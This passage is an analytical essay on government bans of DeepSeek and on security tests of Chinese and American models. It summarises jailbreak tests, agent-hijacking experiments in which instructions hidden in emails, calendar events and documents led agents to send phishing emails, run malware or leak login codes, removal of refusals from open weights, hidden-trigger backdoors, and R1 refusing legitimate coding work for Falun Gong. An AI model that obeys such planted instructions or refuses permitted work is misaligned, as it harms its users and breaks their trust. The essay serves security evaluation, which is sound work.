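The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, argued in *The Frontier Illusion* that Western governments had reacted to a surprise. In its view, countries leading in a technology overestimate how fast a latecomer is catching up, then treat it as an equal and a threat. It thought R1 was a cheaper and less reliable product than its test scores implied. One evaluation found that R1 made things up in 14.3% of cases and V3 in 3.9%. In another, R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests that researchers sent it using an automated jailbreak. The project wanted governments to assess the threat before they regulated.

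This may explain the mood in Washington and on the stock market, but it is a weak objection to the bans themselves. Officials cited concerns about data and espionage, and even an overrated model can send a ministry's documents abroad. If DeepSeek had neglected safety to save money, as the project believed, governments had another reason to keep it off their computers. The project also conceded that DeepSeek had broken privacy laws that predated it, and that this gave regulators legitimate grounds to act.

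Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, put the objection more bluntly, telling Nikkei Asia that DeepSeek had become "a lightning rod for China hawks" and that it hardly mattered any more whether the security concern was real. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, saw little substance in the national security claims and knew of nobody who had gone through the open-source code line by line. Corso's point applies to the model's weights but not to the app, where the issue was who could read users' data once the app had sent it.

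The case for precaution is strongest on government devices. The data there are sensitive, employees can easily use another chatbot, and no test of the software can show whether a Chinese agency will one day ask for the records. In the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices experts react* (2025), Kai Reimer, a professor at the university, called the Australian ban "just prudent data security" and said that government data should not be offshore in any country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed a general ban on Chinese AI because it thought one would deprive American developers of ideas and competition and leave security researchers less familiar with foreign models. It still cited the House bill on government devices as an example of suitably narrow regulation, and this support carries some weight because Cato dislikes bans. CSIS wanted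 a nationwide ban under the law that Congress had written for TikTok, which would burden ordinary users and researchers far more.

Precaution justifies the device bans, but it doesn't fully explain their timing or their focus on DeepSeek. An official who reasoned from Chinese law and the sensitivity of government data would have excluded every Chinese chatbot, and could have done so in 2024. Taiwan came closest, since its 2019 principles already covered risky products as a class. Elsewhere, officials had a sound reason for keeping DeepSeek off official devices, but they applied it first to the one company in the news.

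### The restrictions since then

South Korea's suspension ended first, on 28 April 2025, when DeepSeek restored downloads after accepting the regulator's recommendations and publishing a Korean privacy policy. In Italy, the Garante's ban was still in force in January 2026, although DeepSeek had by then rewritten its policy for European users and appointed a representative in the EU. A separate Italian case, over whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers might be false, ended with binding commitments from the company. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app from their German stores, but neither removed it. Christakis and Raj doubt part of the commissioner's legal argument, because under EU guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users is not making a "transfer" under the rules the commissioner invoked,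 though it must still meet the GDPR's other requirements.

Bans on official use have mostly spread. The Czech Republic adopted one in July 2025, and the Netherlands, under a policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes, told civil servants not to use the app. Lawmakers have also begun to write broader rules. U.S. Congress' *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act* (2026), a bill from January, would cover Chinese applications on federal devices generally, and Texas's longer list now covers many companies at once. The argument from Chinese law implied this broader treatment from the start.

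In June 2026 the US government delayed adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to a trade blacklist, despite concerns that they supported China's military and intelligence services and had tried to gain illicit access to American AI technology, according to the OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks*. The listing would have restricted what the firms could buy from American suppliers, but it would not have stopped anyone from using DeepSeek's app or downloading its weights.

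## Security tests of Chinese and American models

The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 gave almost no reasons based on how its models behaved. Researchers have since compared Chinese and American models on two hazards, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. The developer's country predicted the results very well in the best-known comparison, a US government evaluation from September 2025, but it predicts results less well when the models are otherwise similar.

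### Cisco's test and its coverage

On 31 January 2025, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program then searched for a jailbreak for each one. The attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which the program found a working jailbreak, was 100%. The test cost less than $50.

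Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test" and contrasted it with OpenAI's o1, which had a rate of 26%. SecurityWeek gave only a range for the remaining models, from 36% to 96%. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, had the 96% rate, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 86%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* printed both figures and called Llama's "equally alarming", although it attributed the 86% to a nonexistent "GPT 1.5 Pro". Its headline singled out DeepSeek, as did CX Today's.

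R1 and Llama differed by two requests out of 50, too few to show that either model is easier to jailbreak. Their measured hazard was similar but their salience was very different, and reporters treated R1, the more conspicuous model, more harshly. That supports the salience hypothesis, but it doesn't show that R1 was conspicuous because it was Chinese. R1 was also eleven days old and at the top of the app charts, while Llama 3.1 had been out for six months, and reporters generally prefer new products.

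Salience also influenced what Cisco chose to test. Cisco explained that R1 had dominated the week's headlines, with little discussion of its security. That was a reasonable basis for choosing, because many people had just started using R1. Cisco's explanation of the result is less convincing. It suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, which included reinforcement learning and learning from the outputs of larger models, might have damaged R1's safety mechanisms. But Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did about as badly as R1, and o1, which is a reasoning model, did best.

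### Hijacking and jailbreaks in the US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, published a much larger comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and that the largest differences were in security.

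CAISI ran its hijacking tests in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. Some of them sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

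The twelvefold advantage in the hijacking tests belongs to American "frontier" models, which CAISI's full report identifies as GPT-5 and Opus 4. Both are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights private. The report makes a much weaker claim about the American open-weight model, gpt-oss, which "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models. Some of the twelvefold advantage may therefore reflect a difference between closed and open models. The jailbreak result is harder to explain this way, because the DeepSeek models helped with most of the malicious requests and gpt-oss did not.

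A ratio is also a poor measure of how safe the better model is. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one set of hijacking tests, R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 17 messages would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Against R1, two messages would give a 60% chance. The American models are much better, but a firm that lets one read email from strangers still needs other protection. After testing four configurations of gpt-oss, Cisco similarly concluded that choosing the right model can't provide security by itself.

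Politicians applied the results far beyond DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted one reaction that "PRC [People's Republic of China] models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is not enough to establish a base rate for Chinese models, let alone foreign models in general.

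A model from another Chinese company later produced quite different results. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and in July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of its attacks ever hijacked the model. For each model it compared, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks on one set of scenarios and then used it on another set. The scenarios covered four attacker goals and three places to hide the attacker's instructions: emails, calendar events and documents.

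CAISI also ran a harder test, in which an automated system kept devising new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. The test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack. CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

GLM-5.2 was less consistent at refusing dangerous requests. It refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing working exploits with no openly malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether and how fully a model answered, but not whether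 its answers were correct, so it can't show how much they would help an attacker in practice.

Generalising from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2 would have led to the wrong conclusion about public hijacking attacks but the right one about biology. However, the biology comparison has a complication that affects much of the evidence on Chinese models.

### Other explanations for the differences

A company that runs its own model can add safeguards around it, such as a separate program that screens questions and answers. CAISI tested the American models for security and refusals with these safeguards on, because ordinary customers get them that way. It downloaded three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and ran them on its own servers without added safeguards, as a self-hosting firm might. The American advantage in biology could therefore come from the models, the added safeguards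 or both. CAISI warns that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results.

This comparison is fair for a firm deciding between self-hosting GLM-5.2 and paying for access to an American model, but it is a poor way to find out whether Chinese developers train less cautious models. To test that, CAISI would have to remove the added safeguards from the American models or put equivalent ones around the Chinese models.

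Open weights also create a hazard, whatever the developer's country. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who has published a model's weights can no longer monitor all its users, ban the dangerous ones or withdraw the model. People with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse. The American company OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse unsafe requests, but its own study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), shows how an adversary could disable some of that behaviour by training the model further.

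The ability to modify a downloaded model matters much more for deliberate misuse than for hijacking. A criminal who downloads a model can remove its refusals, so a good score on a jailbreak test is weak evidence that the model will be hard to misuse. A firm that runs an agent on its own servers has no reason to weaken the model, and outsiders who send the agent hostile emails can't change the weights. For that firm, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is a real advantage over DeepSeek's models.

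The leading open-weight models now come mostly from China and the leading closed ones from the United States, so comparing models by country largely means comparing open models with closed ones. Comparing models from the same country or developer helps separate these factors. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the standard version gave harmful answers 0.33% of the time and the Speciale version 11.67%. With jailbreaks, the rates were 9.6% and 45.33%.

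| Models compared | What they have in common | Harmful requests answered under a jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 100% and 96% | Cisco |
| GPT-4o and o1-preview | American, closed, same developer | 86% and 26% | Cisco |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | Chinese, open weights, same developer | 9.6% and 45.33% | *ForesightSafety Bench* |
| R1-0528 and the American reference models | Neither country nor developer | 94% and 8% | NIST |

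The rates are comparable only within a row, because the researchers used different requests and jailbreaks across rows. The last row has the largest gap, so the table doesn't rule out an effect of country, but it also shows that models from one developer can differ enormously in how easily they can be jailbroken. *AgentCanary* (2026), which compared twelve models working as agents, likewise found large security differences within families of related models. It attributes much of the variation to how developers train each model after it has learned to predict text, including how much they emphasise safety. For a buyer, the exact model is therefore better evidence of security than the developer, and the developer is better evidence than the country.

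Release dates are another possible explanation, because developers learn from earlier attacks. GPT-5 came out more than two months after R1-0528. Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released in the same week as the evaluation. But later models aren't always safer, since V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 and less secure. In 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. According to *Security Stress Test*, low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed a known problem. These results are stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about Chinese developers in general, because a few months later CAISI found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, moderately robust to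 public jailbreaks.

The ranking of models can also change with the test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study of leading closed models, compared single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages and found that the models ranked differently under each. A claim that one country's models are safer should therefore specify the kind of attack, and it would be stronger if it held for several kinds.

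### Objections to CAISI's methods

The developer Eric Hartford called the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford makes models that don't refuse requests and openly opposes restrictions on open models, but some of his objections are good. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complains that CAISI blurred the difference between sending data to DeepSeek's servers and running its weights locally. He also points out that CAISI reported no backdoors or spyware in the weights.

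The difference is real, but CAISI ran the weights itself, so its security results apply directly to firms that self-host. Hijacking can also defeat the privacy that self-hosting provides. A local model can't contact anyone by itself, but a hijacked agent with access to an email account can send the firm's passwords to whoever planted the instructions, who may have no connection to China.

Hartford also objects that CAISI left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards. Cisco's result for Llama supports his suspicion. But he overlooks that CAISI tested gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. He describes gpt-oss as "hilariously easy to jailbreak", though it resisted the jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's models did. One American open-weight model is still a weak basis for comparison. Testing several open models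 of about the same age from each country would have shown the effect of origin much more clearly.

Another objection is that CAISI built some of its benchmarks in private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. Secrecy keeps developers from training their models on the questions, but it also lets an agency pick tests that give the result it wants. CAISI addressed this concern in its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which covered only capability and cost. It says it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. It also reported a result that an office determined to discredit Chinese models would be unlikely to publish. It found V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had found DeepSeek's best model more expensive.

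Hartford's strongest argument is about which models CAISI investigates. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and its reports on them include American models mainly for comparison. Investigators who examine one country's products most closely will tend to find more faults in them. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and CAISI has also studied weaknesses in American models. An earlier project to improve hijacking tests used agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. But the country of origin did determine which models' results became the subject of a government announcement.

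Hartford also objects that the report counted downloads of DeepSeek's weights while warning about national security. The number of users matters because it is part of exposure, but the available measures give different rankings. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Its later figures imply that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the first month after each model's release. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, DeepSeek's V3.1 had 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model, according to Ticong. A risk estimate would therefore give more weight to gpt-oss if it used first-month downloads and to DeepSeek if it used OpenRouter queries.

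### Censorship and flawed code

Country of origin is a better guide to political censorship. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In one dataset, 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with such narratives, compared with 2% to 3% of the American models' answers.

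CAISI found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. On an expanded set of questions, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. The category "Chinese model" is therefore misleadingly broad for someone who never uses a model in Chinese. As Hartford notes, CAISI did not look for American political bias, so its tests can't show which models are more biased overall.

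A model's country of origin should predict censorship, because Chinese rules require all generative AI services offered in the country to "adhere to core socialist values". No comparable rule requires Chinese companies to build agents that follow instructions in strangers' emails. Resistance to hijacking depends on how much work a developer puts into it, and a Chinese company that wants to sell agents to businesses has the same reason to do that work as an American one.

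Censorship may also have side effects on tasks unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike asked R1 to write programs for 50 tasks. Within each task, it changed only the customer's description, for example by adding that the customer was based in Tibet. This applies a version of the label test to a model instead of a person. CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

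In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompts had no added phrases, a rate that Lawfare noted was competitive with Western open models. When CrowdStrike told R1 that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 refused after planning a complete answer in its written reasoning.

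The headline of VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* makes the effect sound larger and more general than it was. The Tibet result, a rise from 19% to 27.2%, is an increase of about 43%, or 8 percentage points, and it is CrowdStrike's example of a large effect, not an average. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of phrases, with 250 programs for each, so the Tibet result amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 30 in a single comparison, so it would produce a few such gaps across 121 combinations.

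A more persuasive finding is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, subjects the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, led to significantly less secure code. Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 programs that a person had also rated. Random mistakes by the judge would not create a link between political subjects and insecure code, but the judge could create one if it reacted to the political phrases itself.

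CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected the code it writes. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, and it acknowledges that models from other countries may have their own triggers. The finding still matters to firms that host R1 themselves, because the flaw is in the weights and an ordinary test of coding ability would miss it.

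### What origin adds to a test result

Once a buyer has tested a model, how much its country still matters depends on the quality of the test and on how common the hazard is among each country's models. The numbers in the following example are invented, since nobody has measured the true shares.

Suppose that 70% of Chinese models and 20% of American models are weak, meaning easy to hijack. A test catches 95% of the weak models and wrongly fails 5% of the strong ones. Out of 1,000 Chinese models, 35 of the 700 weak ones and 285 of the 300 strong ones pass, so about 11% of those that pass are weak. Out of 1,000 American models, 10 of the 200 weak ones and 760 of the 800 strong ones pass, so about 1% of those that pass are weak.

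| Chance that the model is easy to hijack (invented figures) | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 70% | 20% |
| After passing | 11% | 1% |
| After failing | 98% | 83% |

A Chinese model that has passed is a better choice here than an untested American model, because its chance of being weak is 11%, compared with 20% for the American one. A firm that went by country alone would choose the wrong model. If both models have passed, the American one is still safer, but the difference in risk shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 10. The firm might reasonably accept that difference for a model that is cheaper or that it can host itself.

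The calculation is easier to adapt when one uses odds, the chance that a model is weak divided by the chance that it is strong:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (share of weak models that pass ÷ share of strong models that pass)

In the example, the fraction in brackets is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, so passing divides the odds by 19 for models from either country. If the test catches only half of the weak models, a Chinese model that passes still has about a 55% chance of being weak, and an American one about 12%. A second test helps most when it uses different attacks, because repeating the same ones will usually miss the same weaknesses.

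Real hijacking tests may be less informative than buyers would like. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack it was tested against, but it was less resistant than American closed models to CAISI's custom attacks. *AgentCanary* found that some agents avoided harmful results without reliably recognising the attack. Such an agent might pass one test and then follow a slightly different malicious instruction.

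If a test can't detect a hazard, weak and strong models pass equally often. The fraction is then 1, and the result gives no reason to change the weight placed on a model's origin. A perfect score against hijacking doesn't show whether a Chinese agency will demand the records of a company's app, or whether someone has trained a model to misbehave on a secret trigger. Officials who restricted DeepSeek over such hazards could consistently ignore good test results, but they needed some other reason to think the hazard more likely in a Chinese product. Chinese intelligence law gave them a reason in the case of data held by DeepSeek, but they had much less evidence that a secret trigger in the weights was more likely.

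New tests can move a hazard out of this category. Before CrowdStrike's study, buyers had no particular reason to check whether mentioning Tibet made R1's code less secure. Now they can run the same comparison on any model, including American ones, and use the results instead of guessing from the developer's country.

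## Experiments that change only the stated country of origin

The security tests compared real models, which differ in training, safeguards and release date as well as in country. The label test removes those differences because everyone gets the same system and is told at random that it is American or Chinese.

If people react differently when only the stated country changes, the cause may be what they infer from the country's name rather than how much the name stands out. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by the advocacy group American Compass (2026), 70% said that Chinese firms are intertwined with the Chinese military. Separating the two explanations requires another comparison, such as stating the country in a headline for some people and in small print for others.

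### One chatbot under two names

The most detailed label experiment on AI is in Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst's *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026). They recruited a sample of American adults that matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants read about a new chatbot, described as either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one. Both were OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot and then debated it for three rounds on either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's opinion. Afterwards the researchers excluded 40 people who could not recall the chatbot's name or country, which left 403.

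Before the debate, the Chinese label lowered human-like trust by 0.26 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues use this term for the belief that a system is honest and cares about people's well-being. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 60% of the American group trusted their chatbot more than the average person in the Chinese group did, compared with 50% had there been no gap. The two groups trusted the chatbot's competence almost equally. A general dislike of Chinese products would probably have lowered both kinds of trust.

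The debates raised average agreement with the chatbot's side from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale (0.59 standard deviations), and the label made no significant difference to the increase. Because a non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small, the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. They set the limit at 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect their study had a good chance of detecting, and the test ruled out anything larger (p = 0.037). The Bayes factor indicated that the data were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on persuasion as if it had one.

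The equivalence limit of 0.28 is generous. It is about five points on the scale, nearly half the average change, so the label could have altered persuasion by a few points and the two groups would still have counted as equivalent. Even the gap in human-like trust was smaller than this limit. The transcripts give stronger evidence. Another language model, which did not know the labels, scored the opinion in each of the participants' 1,209 messages. The two groups moved towards the chatbot's position by almost exactly the same amount, and they were equivalent even under a stricter limit of 0.20. Only 10 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, 4 of the 543 sent to the "American" chatbot and 6 of the 666 sent to the "Chinese" one.

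Those message counts imply 181 people in the American group and 222 in the Chinese group. Random assignment would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 20. If the two groups started out equal, all 40 people the researchers excluded had seen the American label. The Chinese label would then have been much easier to remember, which is a direct sign of salience, although "ZhengheAI" may just be a more distinctive name than "DiscoveryAI". Excluding forgetful people from only one group would also make the groups less comparable.

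Liu and colleagues conclude that Americans withhold some social trust from a rival country's chatbot but still accept its arguments, so labelling AI by origin may offer weak protection against foreign influence operations. They limit this conclusion to short, polite debates on topics where American and Chinese interests don't visibly conflict. The stated origin might matter more if the chatbot argued about Taiwan or pressured people.

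### Fact-checkers, foreign technology and research partners

A label may have more influence when people have no argument to judge. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, collected 139 responses to AI fact-checkers attributed to the United States or China. The stated country affected how credible people found the flagged news, partly by changing how credible they found the fact-checker. Users have to take a fact-checker's verdict largely on trust, whereas the debaters could weigh what GPT-4o told them. That difference could explain why the label affected beliefs in this study and not the other, but 139 responses is a small sample, and neither study compared the two situations.

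*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, the abstract of a seminar presented in Hong Kong, describes an experiment that adds a third label. It attributes an identical model to the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. The third label lets researchers tell whether people mark a rival's model down or their own country's model up. In another experiment in the abstract, messages about technological threats lowered people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. This is closer to a test of salience, because the system's origin stayed the same and only the attention drawn to it changed. The full results do not appear to be public, and without effect sizes we cannot tell whether these reactions are larger than the ones in the American debates.

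Labels also affect what people want their government to do. In a pilot study for *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should restrict or encourage the use of a technology such as AI. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging it by about half a standard deviation. Whether the technology was highly advanced or only average made almost no difference. The pilot's tables are inconsistent about whether support was higher for technology owned by friendly countries than by competitors, so only the gap between domestic and foreign ownership is usable.

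The nearest experiment on officials concerns research funding. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) described a proposed research project to 1,249 people in the US foreign policy community and 7,154 scientists working in the United States. The project was a joint one with scientists in either Germany or China, proposed to the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder. In every version, the research was unclassified, was not subject to export controls and had passed peer review.

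| Should the project get funding? | Policy community, German partner | Policy community, Chinese partner | Scientists, German partner | Scientists, Chinese partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 68% | 28% | 48% | 30% |
| Yes, with conditions | 30% | 60% | 51% | 66% |
| No | 2% | 13% | 2% | 5% |

Most of the policy community in this sample were professors of international relations, and only 254 were current or former officials. The officials reacted more strongly, and 16% of them would have funded the Chinese project without conditions, compared with 34% of the professors. An experiment on academics or the general public may therefore understate how much a Chinese label matters in government.

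The gap was nearly as large for environmental science as for robotics, biotechnology and batteries, although the fields differ in military relevance. This suggests that people were reacting to the country, since a careful assessment of each project's possible uses would probably have produced bigger differences between fields. But most of the people who hesitated over the Chinese project asked for safeguards instead of rejecting it. They often asked that the partner have no military ties and that the research have no use in surveillance, which are sensible requests from someone thinking about hazards.

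The study's design probably made the gap larger than it would be in other settings. The introduction mentioned concerns about foreign influence to all respondents, which may have put them on their guard, and Germany, a close ally, is about the most favourable comparison possible. Furnas and colleagues therefore present their result as China's disadvantage relative to a trusted partner, not an average foreign country.

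### Whose models people trust

Polls can't isolate the effect of a country label, because respondents also draw on what they know or assume about each country's real products. But polls do show that people commonly prefer domestic AI. In 2026 the consultancy Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that people trusted models from their own country most. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives the poll's net trust scores (the share of people who trust a country's models minus the share who distrust them) as +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China.

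Few people outside Japan use Japanese chatbots, so Japan's first place suggests that many respondents were rating the country more than its models. Public First did not poll in China, so China's score was not raised by respondents favoring their own country. Respondents in 11 of the 15 countries nevertheless thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability. As in the GPT-4o experiment, people could doubt a Chinese developer's intentions without doubting its competence. Trust in regulators follows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries more people trusted their own country or the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

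Chinese users favour Chinese models too. Huang, Jia and Pan (*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both domestic and foreign AI products. They trusted DeepSeek more than ChatGPT, by 0.38 standard deviations on emotional trust but only 0.13 on competence and reliability. Among people with little trust in the government's handling of AI, the difference in perceived competence disappeared. The study compared two real products, so part of DeepSeek's advantage may come from better performance in Chinese or from easier access, since people in mainland China need workarounds to reach ChatGPT.

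Interviews suggest reasons for such ratings. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, 17 of 20 regular AI users in Shanghai preferred Chinese tools. Some were proud of them, but an office worker had a practical reason. If a Chinese company leaked her data, she could seek protection as a citizen, but if the leak happened in the United States, she wouldn't know whom to call. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her information away from the US government but trusted ChatGPT more when complaining about her university, because the Chinese government would not see it. She chose a model according to who could harm her with the information she was sharing, but in a poll her preference for DeepSeek would look like national loyalty.

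### Stated trust and actual choices

Distrust often has little effect on what people use. Most people in the Public First poll who said they distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Greenberg's *3 in 5 UK Execs Don’t Trust US Tech* describes a survey by the technology fair VivaTech in which 92% of executives said they would favour a technology supplier of their own nationality, and 47% would make it the deciding factor. Yet four in ten had given company information to an AI tool they did not fully trust.

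The way a survey asks about nationality may also make it seem more important. YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2026) asked five samples of Europeans to pick up to two things that mattered most when choosing a provider of services such as email or cloud storage. Only 4% to 14% picked a headquarters in the EU or an allied country, while 40% to 45% picked price. Consumers and executives have different concerns, so the two surveys are not directly comparable. But a question that mentions only nationality draws attention to it and leaves out considerations, such as price and quality, that compete with it in a real purchase.

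Distrust may affect official decisions more than personal ones. People who give up ChatGPT lose a useful tool, but they lose nothing by telling a researcher that the government should restrict foreign technology, and an official who bans an app mostly inconveniences other people. This could explain why labels had small effects on the debaters and large ones on the policy community, but the studies also differed in their subjects and questions, so this is a guess.

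Trust also differs from an estimate of risk. A person can doubt that a Chinese developer cares about users and still think a data leak is very unlikely, or admire an American company and still expect its agent to fall for a phishing email. None of these studies tested whether the country label changed people's estimates of how likely a specific harm was.

### An experiment on buyers and safety evaluators

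A direct test of the salience hypothesis would use the people who make the decisions, since the public may not respond the same way. *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* gave ordinary Americans and State Department employees the same choices about military action and found stronger preferences among the employees. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats?* (2023) studied public purchasing in general, asking more than 900 procurement officers in Finland and Germany to judge hypothetical procurement outcomes with varying features. The officers cared most about avoiding suppliers that had performed badly before. No published experiment appears to have given procurement officers or AI safety evaluators the same AI system under different national labels.

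Such an experiment could ask officers to choose between pairs of fictional offers for an AI agent. The offers would vary at random in price, the developer's country, the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded in tests, and whether the developer or the agency hosts the model. Some officers would see the country at the top of the offer, and others would see it in an annex on ownership. All officers would also estimate the chance that each system leaks confidential documents within a year.

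The explanations for a preference against Chinese models predict different choices. Officers worried about Chinese intelligence law should mind the label much more when the developer hosts the model than when their own agency does. Officers worried about a hidden fault in the weights should mind it in both cases, but the label's position should not matter to those who read the whole offer. If officers respond to salience, the label should affect their choices more at the top of the offer than in the annex. The choices would also show how many extra successful hijackings per hundred attempts officers would accept to avoid a Chinese developer, and whether that trade-off is reasonable given the leak risk they estimate.

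Experiments on safety evaluators would be most useful if they measured how evaluators spend their time. Researchers could give them identical transcripts under American and Chinese developers' names and ask how serious each failure is and how many hours of further testing the model needs. Language models used as graders would need the same check, because evaluators often rely on them, as CrowdStrike did with R1's code. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a study in which language models judged identical texts differently depending on the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authorship. It recommends running each evaluation with and without the source. Evaluators could do this now by removing the developer's name from the transcripts and grading them again.

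## US decisions in 2026 on Chinese open-weight models and on Anthropic's models

In the summer of 2026 the US government had to decide what to do about American and Chinese models that posed the same hazard, because both were good at breaking into computers. Its most drastic order made an American company withdraw its two newest models, which suggests that officials were not reacting mainly to Chinese origin.

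### Why Anthropic had to withdraw two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners who use it to defend software.

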